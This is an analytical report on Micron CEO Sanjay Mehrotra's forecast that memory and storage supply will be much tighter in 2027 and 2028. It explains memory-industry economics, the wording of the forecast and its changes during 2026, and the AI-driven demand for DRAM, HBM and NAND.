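# Sanjay Mehrotra's forecast of tighter memory supply in 2027 and 2028

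## How the memory business works

Micron Technology, of Boise, Idaho, makes memory chips for servers, personal computers, phones and cars. On 30 September 2026 its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that memory and storage supply would be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Supply is tight when customers want more memory at current prices than makers can ship. Judging this forecast requires knowing how memory makers add output and set prices, and why the business has so often swung from shortage to glut.

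### Products and makers

Almost all of Micron's revenue comes from two kinds of chip, DRAM and NAND. DRAM is fast working memory that holds the data a machine is currently using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND is flash memory, which keeps data without power, so solid-state drives and phones use it to store files. Micron's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, shows $28.6 billion of DRAM revenue and $8.5 billion of NAND revenue for the year that ended in August 2025.

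High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a type of DRAM. The maker stacks several chips and connects them vertically through the silicon. The stack sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data much faster than an ordinary memory module could. All other DRAM, from server modules to the low-power chips in phones, is called conventional DRAM.

The buyers are cloud companies, server and PC makers, phone makers, carmakers and industrial firms. Ten customers account for about half of Micron's revenue. Data centers have become the largest market. Micron's two data center units brought in $34.3 billion of its $54.2 billion revenue, or 63%, in the quarter to 3 September 2026, according to figures in *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社.

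Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, and Micron. They took 87% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which the research firm TrendForce put at $192.6 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). CXMT of China is the next largest, with 9% by Counterpoint's separate count, which 凤凰网 reported in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). NAND has more sellers. TrendForce ranks Micron fourth, just behind Kioxia of Japan, according to 박's *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (2026). The latest quarterly HBM shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* are for the second quarter of 2026.

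| Market | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, third quarter 2026 | 37.8% | 28.7% | 20.6% | Evertiq |
| NAND, third quarter 2026 | 27.9% | about 18% | about 14% | 박; last two worked out from revenue |
| HBM, second quarter 2026 | 33% | 50% | 18% | Counterpoint Research |

Market shares in HBM can change quickly. Samsung had 15% of the market in the second quarter of 2025 and more than doubled its share within a year, with most of the gain coming from SK hynix.

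### From wafer to bits

Memory chips begin as wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimeters across. A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits on each wafer in a long series of steps, inside a dust-free cleanroom because a speck of dirt can ruin a circuit. Workers then cut the wafer into chips, package them and test them. The industry counts its output in bits, the ones and zeros a chip can hold, since a newer chip may hold far more than an older one of the same size. Roughly:

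bits produced = wafers processed × chips per wafer × share of chips that work × bits per chip

Yield is the share of chips that work. Makers improve it as they gain experience with a design, but it cannot exceed 100%, so lasting growth has to come from the other terms in the formula.

One source of supply growth is denser design. Every few years a maker moves to a new manufacturing generation, or node, and fits more bits onto the same wafer. In NAND it can also stack more layers of memory cells, or store four bits in a cell instead of three. This requires new machines but often no new building, so it is the quicker of the two sources. In September 2025 Mehrotra expected the move to Micron's newest DRAM node to supply most of the company's DRAM growth in calendar 2026, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). But gains from denser design may be slowing.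 Micron warned investors in June 2025 that technical barriers might keep it from shrinking its products at the historical rate.

The other source is more wafers, which requires new cleanrooms once the existing ones are full. A new fab takes years because the company has to prepare the site, put up the building, install specialized equipment and then bring yields up to a commercial level. Micron said in its 10-K that building in the United States is especially difficult because fab construction has been rare there in recent years and several chip companies now compete for the same small pool of experienced builders.

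Supply also depends on the mix of products, because each bit of HBM takes up more wafer area than a bit of conventional DRAM. A maker that shifts wafers to HBM therefore ships fewer bits in total, even with every machine running.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much memory is sold, because it also rises when prices do. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, found that NAND revenue rose by around 400% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while shipments in bits grew by only 14%. Quarterly DRAM revenue rose from about $41 billion to $193 billion over the same period, according to TrendForce.

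### Contract and spot prices

Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the makers for a set period, typically a quarter. The spot price, for immediate delivery, changes daily, so traders treat it as an early signal. It applies to a smaller part of the market, so contract prices determine what Micron earns.

Contract prices can rise faster than forecast within a single quarter. At the end of October 2025, memory makers and cloud companies were still negotiating fourth-quarter contracts when TrendForce raised its estimate of that quarter's price increase for conventional DRAM from 8–13% to 18–23% (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). Four weeks later, TrendForce (2025) expected an increase of 45–50%.

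Memory companies have long signed agreements that run for more than a year, but these seldom fixed the price. In the autumn of 2025, Micron still described its customers as "generally reluctant to enter into long-term, fixed-price purchase contracts", and its long-term agreements left price and quantity open to regular renegotiation. But by the fourth quarter of 2026, price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of the DRAM that customers were buying, according to a TrendForce estimate reported by Evertiq. With these ceilings, contract prices may level off while customers still cannot get all the memory they ask for, so a slower rise in prices is weaker evidence of an easing shortage than it used to be.

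### Why shortages turn into gluts

Memory prices swing more than those of most manufactured goods. Micron told investors that, over the five years to mid-2025, the yearly change in its average DRAM price ranged from an increase in the low-teens percent range to a decrease in the high-40s percent range. For NAND, it ranged from an increase in the low 30s to a decrease in the low 50s. At times Micron sold chips for less than they cost to make.

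The delay in adding supply starts the swing. When demand jumps, makers cannot ship many more bits for a year or two, so buyers bid up prices. High prices lead every maker to add capacity at about the same time. Buyers, worried about running out, order more than they need and store the surplus, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Eventually the new output arrives, or buyers decide they have enough and draw on their stocks for a few months, or both.

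Prices then fall a long way, because much of the cost of a fab, such as its building and machines, is the same whether it runs or stands idle. A maker that cuts production saves little and spreads its fixed costs over fewer bits, so it has reason to keep selling at almost any price above the cost of materials and power. Makers of conventional DRAM also have little protection from price competition, because their products follow industry standards and a server maker can usually replace one company's modules with another's. Morningstar, in *Micron Technology Inc MU*, sees no cost advantage over rivals that would let Micron earn steady profits through the cycle. HBM is less interchangeable, since each customer tests and approves a particular maker's product for a particular processor, but it uses the same supply of wafers as other DRAM. If makers build more HBM capacity than AI companies want,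 they can switch it to conventional DRAM, which Micron lists among its risks.

The downturn of 2023 shows the whole sequence. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that memory prices rose during the pandemic, when shutdowns interrupted manufacturing, and that big companies overbought once chips became available again. Then they stopped buying. On Micron's December 2022 call, Mehrotra described the worst imbalance between supply and demand in 13 years and said Micron was significantly cutting equipment spending and the number of wafers it started (MarketBeat transcript). The company also planned to cut about 10% of its staff, Fortune (2022) reported. In the next quarter, Micron took a $1.4 billion charge on its inventory and had the largest quarterly loss in its history. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was about −31% that quarter and −16% the quarter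 after.

In a CNBC interview on 30 June 2026, which 金融界 reported in *美光CEO发声“甩锅* (2026), Mehrotra said that in 2023 Micron's prices had fallen to a third of their earlier level. That is a steeper fall than in Micron's own filing, where average prices in the worst year fell by a little under half for DRAM and a little over half for NAND. Both could be right if Mehrotra was measuring from the peak to the bottom, over more than one year, or had particular products in mind. The data firm FactSet put Micron's gross margin for fiscal 2023 at −7.3%, and capital expenditure, the money spent on buildings and equipment, dropped from $12.1 billion to $7.7 billion.

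That cut of more than a third matters for 2027 because fabs that were not started in 2023 are not producing chips now. Other companies also held back. Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by 9to5Mac, that "a lot of the industry investments got shut down in 2023". Micron's executives have reason to stress this, since they have used it to answer complaints about today's prices, but the fall in the company's own spending supports their claim.

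By the summer of 2026 Micron's adjusted gross margin had reached 87%. Analysts disagree about whether the memory cycle has changed for good. Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi, in remarks carried by 凤凰网, argues that AI has turned memory from an ordinary commodity into a scarce resource. But memory is scarce in every shortage, so scarcity alone is weak evidence of what will follow. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues more specifically that long-term supply agreements make large buyers less dependent on the spot market and could dampen the cycle's swings. No downturn has yet tested the new agreements. Morningstar still regards both DRAM and NAND as highly cyclical and sees a peak ahead.

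### Earnings calls and Micron's calendar

Companies listed in the United States publish results every quarter, and most then hold a conference call for investors. Micron's September 2025 call followed the usual order. The head of investor relations read a legal notice, Mehrotra discussed products, factories and the market outlook, and the chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, covered the accounts and gave guidance. Analysts from banks and research firms then asked questions, and the executives answered without a script. Micron posts the prepared remarks on its website.

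Guidance is a company's forecast of its own results for the next quarter, given as a range. In September 2025 Murphy guided to revenue of $12.5 billion, plus or minus $300 million. Micron (2025) reported actual revenue of $13.64 billion that December, well above the top of the range. Executives tend to be less precise about the whole industry. They may forecast "high-teens" growth or call the market tight, and no single figure in a later earnings release will show whether they were right.

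US law gives both kinds of statement some protection. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win damages over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labeled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Each call therefore opens with a notice that points listeners to the risk factors in Micron's filings. Micron also says it has no obligation to update its forecasts. The protection does not cover false statements about present or past facts, such as the volume of contracts already signed.

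Micron (2026) scheduled the 2026 call for 2:30 p.m. Mountain time on 30 September, when it was already 1 October in East Asia, and much of the world's press reported it under the later date.

Micron's financial year ends on the Thursday closest to 31 August, so fiscal 2026 ended on 3 September 2026 and fiscal 2027 began the next day. The revenue figures below come from Micron's December release, Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026) and 财联社.

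| Fiscal quarter | Last day | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter, fiscal 2026 | 27 November 2025 | $13.64 billion |
| Second quarter, fiscal 2026 | 26 February 2026 | $23.86 billion |
| Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | 28 May 2026 | $41.46 billion |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | 3 September 2026 | $54.23 billion |
| First quarter, fiscal 2027 | 3 December 2026 | $61.5 billion, plus or minus $1.5 billion (guidance) |

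Fiscal 2026 had 53 weeks, with the extra week in the fourth quarter. Revenue that quarter rose 31% from the previous quarter, but revenue per week rose only about 21%.

Micron generally forecasts industry supply and demand by calendar year and its own revenue and spending by fiscal year. Calendar 2027 covers roughly the last eight months of fiscal 2027 and the first four of fiscal 2028, so a spending plan for fiscal 2027 and a supply forecast for calendar 2027 apply to different periods.

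## What Mehrotra said, and how the forecast changed during 2026

Micron released its results for the quarter to 3 September at 4:02 p.m. Eastern time on 30 September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026), about half an hour before its earnings call was scheduled to start. Revenue was 6.4% above analysts' consensus estimate, and investors on the call wanted to know how long such results could last. Customers also follow these calls, and by then Micron was discussing 2028 supply with many of them. The forecast may still be accurate, but its wording is worth reading closely because a prediction of worse shortages gives customers a reason to sign.

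### The words of the forecast

In his prepared remarks, Mehrotra said he expected supply and demand for memory and storage to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028 than they were in 2026" (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Memory here means DRAM and storage means NAND, so the forecast covers both of Micron's main products. He added that even with the industry's planned new cleanrooms, Micron had no "line of sight to when supply and demand will return to balance".

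Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026), which summarizes Morales (2026), an article with the same title, gives a looser version of the forecast. It quotes Mehrotra as seeing "greater tightness in the industry in 2027 and in 2028 versus 2026". He said that demand would exceed supply in both years and that the balance between supply and demand was "only getting tighter". This sounds like an unscripted answer to an analyst, though Slashdot does not place it in the call and runs it straight into the prepared sentence about line of sight.

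The two versions agree on the direction and the years, but the written text's "much tighter" is stronger than the spoken "greater," which could mean only slightly greater. Executives are likely to be more careful in writing than when speaking freely, so "much" was probably a deliberate choice.

### What the forecast claims and what it leaves out

The forecast compares 2027 and 2028 with 2026, but not with each other. The prepared sentence would still be true if the shortage peaked in 2027 and eased during 2028, as long as 2028 remained much tighter than 2026. The headlines of Swain's and Morales's articles, which describe the shortage as tightening through 2028, go further than that sentence. The spoken remark about conditions "only getting tighter" gives them some support, but it describes the trend at the time of the call and doesn't forecast how conditions will change over the next two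 years.

Using 2026 as the baseline also makes the forecast easier to meet than it sounds, because the shortage deepened during that year. On the call, chief financial officer Mark Murphy called inventories and supply "extremely tight" and said that in the latest quarter Micron's DRAM prices had risen by a high-teens percentage and its NAND prices by about 30%. If Mehrotra meant tighter than the 2026 average, 2027 would qualify even if conditions stayed as they were in September. "Much tighter" suggests that he expected more than this, but he did not say whether he was comparing with the year's average or its end.

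Mehrotra's forecast covers the whole industry, so most of the supply in it belongs to Micron's competitors. He can see Micron's orders and building plans directly, but for Samsung, SK hynix, Kioxia and CXMT he has to rely on their announcements and on estimates. By contrast, Micron can check its own contracts to verify his statement on the same call that customers had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. The forecast also treats DRAM and NAND together, and Mehrotra did not say whether both would tighten by the same amount.

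An executive who has "line of sight" to a result can trace how present plans lead to it. Mehrotra was therefore describing what Micron could see, not predicting that the shortage would outlast 2028. According to 鲍's Chinese account of the call, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*, Mehrotra blamed a structural gap between the growth rates of demand and supply, and said that customers kept asking for more on top of their earlier requests. He took account of the cleanrooms that memory makers had planned by September, but could not account for factories not yet announced or an unexpected fall in demand.

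This makes the line-of-sight statement very hard to prove wrong. If supply and demand returned to balance in mid-2028, Micron could truthfully say that it had not foreseen this in 2026. The comparison with 2026 is riskier for Mehrotra, because ample supply in 2027 would contradict it.

He did not say how large a gap he meant by "much", either in bits or as a share of demand, and he gave no probability and no date for the end of the shortage. He also didn't mention a price in either sentence, although tightness depends on price, because a high enough price will always reduce demand to the level of supply. If memory is very expensive in 2027 but few customers are still waiting for deliveries, two analysts could therefore disagree about whether Mehrotra was right.

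### From "beyond 2026" to 2028

Nine months earlier, Micron expected only that tight conditions would last "beyond calendar 2026", according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), dated 17 December 2025. MarketBeat's transcript of the call (2025) likewise includes a forecast that supply would fall substantially short of demand through 2026 and beyond.

On 18 March 2026, Micron said it could meet only part of its customers' demand, according to *Micron (NASDAQ: MU) Reports Strong Q2 as AI Demand Strains Supply* (Miller, 2026). It planned capital expenditure of more than $25 billion for fiscal 2026, compared with the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and a further increase of more than $10 billion in fiscal 2027. "We project our fiscal 2027 capex to step up meaningfully," Mehrotra said in *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (Bloomberg, 2026).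 The plan implied that Micron expected demand to stay strong for years after 2027, since a company putting up new buildings that year would need it to.

Two months later Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, spoke at a J.P. Morgan conference. On 20 May, S&P Global (2026) summarized his view as being that supply constraints would last "well beyond calendar 2026". Bhatia also said prices and volumes were higher than Micron had expected.

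Mehrotra then extended the forecast by a full year. On the call of 24 June, he expected tight conditions to continue "beyond calendar 2027", according to the transcript *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. 财联社's *美光CEO：存储供需紧张格局将持续至2027自然年之后* (2026) reported that he attributed this to demand for AI across the whole supply chain and to structural limits on supply. He also expected supply to "improve gradually in 2028", but had no line of sight to the point where it would catch up with demand. Many reports in October treated that phrase as the news of the September call, but he had used it three months earlier.

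In December 2025, Micron's forecast named 2026, which would end about twelve months later. In June 2026 the date named was the end of 2027, eighteen months away, and in September the forecast ran to the end of 2028, twenty-seven months away. None of the earlier forecasts turned out to be wrong, because they used the word "beyond" and gave no end date. The statements from December to June were about how long the shortage would last, but in September Mehrotra said that it would get worse.

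Demand kept exceeding Micron's expectations, which may be why the company kept extending its forecast. In the spring it guided to about $33.5 billion of revenue for the quarter to 28 May and then took in 24% more. A company that keeps underestimating its own sales may well have underestimated the length of the shortage too. But managers in a cyclical business can also extend a forecast simply because the last few quarters went well, and they have most reason to do so shortly before the market turns. The sequence of forecasts fits both explanations, and only evidence from outside Micron can show which is right.

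### Whether September contradicts June

In June Mehrotra expected supply to improve in 2028, and in September he expected supply to be much tighter in 2028 than in 2026. These statements can both be true because the June forecast is about how much memory the industry makes, while the September forecast is about how that amount compares with what customers want.

Both can be true. Suppose makers ship 100 units of memory in 2026 and customers want 150. The fill rate is the share of requested memory that customers receive.

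| Year | Supply | Demand | Shortfall | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 67% |
| 2027 | 120 | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| 2028 | 155 | 250 | 95 | 62% |

Supply grows by 20% in 2027 and by 29% in 2028, so supply improves in 2028, as Mehrotra said in June. Customers also receive a slightly larger share of what they ask for than in 2027. But supply is tighter in 2028 than in 2026, as he said in September.

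The example also shows that "tighter" can mean either a lower fill rate or a larger shortfall in units. The fill rate falls whenever demand grows by a larger percentage than supply. The shortfall is harder to reduce because demand starts from a higher level. At a fill rate of 67%, supply's percentage growth has to be one and a half times demand's to keep the shortfall from widening. In the example, the fill rate rises in 2028 but the shortfall still widens. Mehrotra did not say which measure he was using.

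Micron's view of supply seems to have changed little over the summer. On 15 September Sumit Sadana, now a senior adviser to Mehrotra, said that meaningful new supply would only begin to arrive in 2028 and would build in the years after, according to 赵 in *美光高管：存储决定AI上限，实质性新增产能要到2028年后*. This is close to the gradual improvement that Mehrotra had described in June. At the end of September, he similarly said in prepared remarks that production from a new fab "gradually becomes more meaningful starting a few quarters after initial output".

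Demand is the more likely reason for the new wording. 鲍 reported that Mehrotra said on the September call that industry demand had strengthened further since the previous call. Micron also raised its planned capital expenditure for fiscal 2027. Its March figures implied more than $35 billion, and by mid-September Sadana was speaking of more than $45 billion. On 30 September Micron expected to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the fiscal year alone and more in the second. Micron could consistently plan more building and forecast a worse shortage if the new buildings come too late to help much before the end of 2028. It intended most of the extra money for construction, which comes well before any output.

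Mehrotra's September statement therefore adds to his June one. In June he said that supply would improve in 2028, but not that the shortage would ease to below its 2026 level by then. That was a natural conclusion to draw, though, and Swain notes that earlier industry forecasts had similarly put supply and demand back in balance in 2028.

### The forecast in November

Mehrotra repeated the forecast on 18 November 2026, in an on-stage interview at the Tomorrow X Summit in Austin, Texas. He said supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속*. He said customers needed more memory and storage because AI models were getting larger and AI agents were spreading, and he expected Micron's results to be better in 2027 than in 2026. The interviewer asked what would happen if demand for AI chips fell by 10–15% in 2029 and customers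 wanted to get out of their contracts. Mehrotra answered that the contracts would hold, which addresses Micron's income but not whether memory would still be scarce.

An English version of the forecast reached investors a few days later, when the technology analyst Beth Kindig posted it on X. In it Mehrotra says Micron has already forecast that both 2027 and 2028, counted as calendar years, would be "even tighter" than 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO says memory supply gets even tighter in 2027 and 2028* (2026) carried the post on 23 November without naming the occasion. It presented the forecast as a new extension of Micron's outlook, although Mehrotra said Micron had made it before. "Much" had become "even", but one word in a short quotation on social media is too little evidence of a retreat.

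Kota Nosaka, president of Micron Memory Japan, also expected AI to put more strain on DRAM supply in 2027 and 2028, and said that customers were receiving about 50% of the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*, published on 28 November. Mehrotra's forecast has no such starting figure. If DRAM supply tightens further from that level, customers should receive less than half of what they request.

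However, the figure covers DRAM but not NAND, and it describes late 2026, when the shortage was probably worse than the year's average. It also depends on how much customers order, and buyers over-order in a shortage. A low fill rate can therefore exaggerate the shortage, and it can rise quickly once they stop over-ordering.

### Dates and years that coverage got wrong

Mehrotra made the forecast on a call in September, US time. American technology sites and the Asian press published their articles on 1 October, and some reports wrongly date the call itself to October. Sources also disagree about the date of the June call. Fortune (2026) placed it on a Tuesday night, but 财联社 correctly gave Wednesday, 24 June.

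A more serious error is that in 鲍's Chinese quotation, Mehrotra compares *fiscal* 2027 and 2028 with *fiscal* 2026, while the English text has "calendar". The slip probably happened in translation, since the summary at the top of the same article gives the years simply as 2027 and 2028. Chinese has a clear term for a calendar year, 自然年, which 财联社 had used for the June forecast.

Fiscal 2027 and 2028 run from 4 September 2026 to 31 August 2028. The mistaken version of the forecast, which uses these fiscal years, leaves out the last four months of 2028, when the new factories should be adding more supply than at any earlier point in the period. It also compares supply with fiscal 2026 instead of calendar 2026. Fiscal 2026 began in late August 2025, before the steepest price increases, so it includes several months when memory was easier to get than at any time in calendar 2026. Both changes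 make the forecast easier to fulfill, so checking it against Micron's fiscal-year figures tests a weaker claim than the one Mehrotra made.

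## Why Micron expects demand to outgrow supply

Mehrotra attributes the shortage to demand that keeps growing faster than supply. On the supply side, Micron expects industry bit shipments to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage each year in 2027 and 2028. It bases its case for faster demand growth mostly on how AI models use memory and how many servers its customers plan to install.

### What AI models keep in memory

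A language model consists mainly of weights, numbers set during training that the model uses to compute its answers. A model with 70 billion weights, small by the standards of 2026, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per weight. To produce each token, roughly a short word, the processor has to read nearly all the weights. If the memory delivers 7 terabytes (TB) a second, reading 140 GB takes 20 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 50 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Accelerators, the processors that run AI models, therefore need HBM beside them. Sumit Sadana made the same argument in September, in the interview that 赵 reported, saying that models have to sit in memory and that the connection between memory and processor has become the bottleneck.

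Operators get more out of each reading of the weights by serving many requests at once, since every request uses the same ones. But each request also needs memory of its own. The model saves intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again for the next token. Engineers call these saved results the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers in it). Its size for one request is roughly:

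2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

If the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, each token takes about 0.33 MB of memory. A request with 100,000 tokens of context, about the length of a novel, takes 33 GB. A hundred such requests running at once take 3.3 TB, more than 20 times as much as the weights.

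By 鲍's account, Mehrotra said on the September call that AI work needs more memory because models are getting larger, contexts are getting longer and more requests run at once. Doubling both the context length and the number of simultaneous requests quadruples the amount of stored context. Engineers can also shrink the stored context, for example by using one byte for each number instead of two, which halves its size. Demand for memory could therefore grow more slowly than the use of AI, unless AI companies use the saved memory for longer contexts.

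Training a model takes more memory per weight than running the finished model, which is called inference. One common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, because it keeps a second, more precise copy of each weight along with the latest adjustment and two running averages of past adjustments. For 70 billion weights, that is 1.1 TB, eight times what the finished model needs for its weights. But only inference memory depends on how many people use the model, so Micron has better reason to expect lasting growth from inference than from training.

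### Memory per server, and more servers

Accelerators are getting more memory with each generation. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), a 12-chip stack of HBM4, the memory generation it began shipping in volume early in 2026, holds 36 GB, and a 16-chip stack holds 48 GB. Switching from 12-chip to 16-chip stacks would increase the memory of an accelerator with eight stacks from 288 GB to 384 GB.

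The ordinary processors that work alongside accelerators are also getting more memory. Micron's new 256 GB module of low-power DRAM allows up to 2 TB per processor, four times as much as a year earlier. A rack of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system holds up to 12 TB of standard server DRAM. These figures are maximums, so they indicate where designs are heading, but an average server contains less.

AI agents increase demand for servers without accelerators. Between calls to the model, an agent may run code, search files or query a database, and ordinary processors with conventional DRAM do most of that work. In March, Micron cited both agents and companies replacing old machines as reasons for strong demand for traditional servers. It did not say how much each contributed. The split matters for 2027 and 2028 because a company that replaces its servers in 2026 has little need to do so again a year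 later.

In March, Micron expected server shipments to grow by a low-teens percentage in 2026. By September it expected high-teens growth in both 2026 and 2027, but slightly less growth in memory per server than it had previously assumed, because supply was tight (鲍). Some of the extra servers were therefore possible only because each would contain less memory than Micron had assumed. If shipments grow 18% in a year and we assume the average server contains 10% more DRAM, servers need about 30% more DRAM in total (1.18 × 1.10 = 1.30). Two fairly ordinary growth rates can therefore combine to make demand grow faster than supply.

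Data centers also need more NAND. Operators can move stored context from DRAM to solid-state drives while a user is away, then reload it later instead of recomputing it. Solid-state drives are also replacing hard disks for bulk storage. Micron's revenue from data center drives was nearly $10 billion in the quarter to 3 September, more than ten times the figure a year earlier and over two-thirds of its NAND revenue. Much of that increase came from higher prices, as it did across the NAND industry.

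### Whether data centers can outweigh PCs and phones

Micron expected data centers to account in 2026 for more than half of industry demand in bits, for the first time in both DRAM and NAND. Demand from the rest of the market is growing much more slowly, if at all. Micron warned in September that shipments of PCs and phones could both fall by a double-digit percentage in 2026. If they fall by 12%, the average device would need about 14% more memory to keep total memory use in PCs and phones from falling.

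The recommended memory for PCs that run AI agents locally is at least 32 GB, twice the average, and nearly 80% of flagship phones shipped in late 2025 had at least 12 GB of DRAM, up from under 20% a year earlier. But flagship phones are a small part of the market, and makers of cheap phones have a strong incentive to cut memory when its price rises.

If demand outside data centers stays flat, data center demand, at half of the total, must rise 44% in a year for overall demand to match supply growth of 22%. The required rate falls as data centers' share increases, but 44% is still well above the 30% in the server example. For Mehrotra's forecast to hold, either AI systems' memory needs must grow faster than the server shipments suggest, or demand for PCs and phones must recover.

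However, server shipments may understate the growth in demand, because customers cannot install servers without memory. Micron said in March that shortages of DRAM and NAND were limiting sales of both AI and traditional servers, so its shipment forecasts reflect what customers can get, which may be much less than they would buy.

The forecasts for HBM suggest faster growth. On its December 2025 call, Micron said it expected industry HBM sales to rise about 40% a year, from about $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, according to Statementdog's *美光科技 (MU) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. It had previously expected sales to reach $100 billion two years later. Micron has since brought its $100 billion forecast forward from 2028 to 2027, which implies growth of almost 70% a year. These dollar figures include price increases. Micron has agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM at significantly higher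 prices than in 2026, so HBM bits will grow more slowly than HBM sales.

### Cars and robots come later

Micron also expects what it calls physical AI, mainly self-driving cars and humanoid robots, to need large amounts of memory. The average car contains about 16 GB of DRAM. In March, Micron said Level 4 cars, which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over, require more than 300 GB. In September, it said they typically have more than 200 GB, along with several terabytes of storage. According to 鲍, Micron expects humanoid robots to need about as much as these cars.

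These machines will add little to memory demand in 2027 and 2028, though Mehrotra expects them to become an important source of demand by the end of the decade. A million Level 4 cars with 200 GB each would use as much DRAM as about 17 million phones with 12 GB each, and phone makers sell roughly a billion phones a year. Robots could matter more if companies build them in very large numbers, but Micron's estimates of memory per machine don't help predict how many companies will build.

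### Why supply grows by only 20-odd percent

Micron raised its estimates of industry supply during 2026. The September figures come from 鲍.

| Growth in industry bit shipments | Forecast in March 2026 | Forecast in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 2026 | low 20s percent | mid-20s percent |
| NAND, 2026 | about 20% | low 20s percent |
| NAND, 2027 and 2028 | none | about mid-20s percent a year |

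In the same six months, Micron became more pessimistic about the shortage even though it raised its supply forecast, so its demand forecast must have risen by more. It also expects NAND to be tight in both 2027 and 2028, even though it expects NAND supply to grow slightly faster in those years than in 2026.

Makers cannot raise output much faster because each new manufacturing node adds fewer bits per wafer than the last. Mehrotra told investors in June that growth therefore depends on more wafers, which require new cleanrooms, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. For example, a maker that wants 22% more bits needs about 9% more wafers if a new node gives it 12% more bits per wafer. If the node gives only 8% more, the maker needs about 13% more wafers, and that much extra cleanroom space every year.

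Makers can use existing cleanroom space to produce more of one kind of memory only by producing less of another. Micron said on the June call (transcript on Moomoo) that the industry was moving cleanroom space from NAND to DRAM. This slightly eases the DRAM shortage but worsens the NAND shortage, which helps explain why Mehrotra could cover both in one forecast. Even a maker with spare machines is slow to increase output. 赵 reported Sadana's estimate that HBM takes about 2,000 steps in the fab and about five months from the start of production to delivery.

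### The HBM trade ratio

The HBM trade ratio is the wafer capacity used to make a bit of HBM divided by the capacity used to make a bit of conventional DRAM. In May, Manish Bhatia said the ratio was more than three and rising with each generation of HBM, according to S&P Global.

The difference arises partly because HBM chips use some of their area for the vertical connections that run through the stack and for the circuits that move data in and out quickly. Stacking causes further losses, because one bad chip or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, a 12-layer stack works about 89% of the time and a 16-layer stack about 85% of the time.

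Take a maker with 100 units of wafer capacity, each of which could produce one unit of conventional DRAM. If *h* units go to HBM and the trade ratio is *r*, then:

total bits = (100 − *h*) + *h* ÷ *r*

| Capacity used for HBM | Trade ratio | HBM bits | Conventional bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 6.7 | 80 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

Moving from 20 units to 30 gives AI customers 50% more HBM but cuts total bits by about 8%, from 86.7 to 80. PC makers, phone makers and buyers of ordinary servers have to share 12.5% less conventional DRAM. If the maker wants total bits to grow by 22% that year, it needs to expand capacity by 32%. The last row shows that with a ratio of four, the maker needs 40 units of capacity to produce the HBM it got from 30.

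The ratio is likely to rise during Mehrotra's forecast period, because Micron plans to start volume production of HBM4E, the next generation of HBM, in 2027. Micron also expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM through 2028.

But makers decide how much capacity to give to HBM, and in 2026 they had less reason to expand it than these growth rates suggest. At a ratio of three, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as conventional DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Conventional DRAM rose so much in price in 2026 that it earned Micron a higher gross margin than HBM. Micron said in September that its higher HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the difference. It has also been keeping its share of the HBM market in line with its share of the whole DRAM market, according to 杨 in *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO：内存已成AI时代战略资产*. If conventional DRAM remains more profitable,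 makers could hold back on HBM, and total bits would grow faster than in the example. AI companies would have to make do with fewer accelerators or pay more for HBM.

### How a gap in growth rates becomes a shortage

Small differences in growth rates compound. In an illustration with invented starting levels, supply is 100 units in 2026 and customers want 125 at current prices. Supply then grows by 22% a year, in line with Micron's outlook, and demand grows by 30%.

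| Year | Supply | Demand | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 125 | 80% |
| 2027 | 122 | 162.5 | 75% |
| 2028 | 148.8 | 211.3 | 70% |

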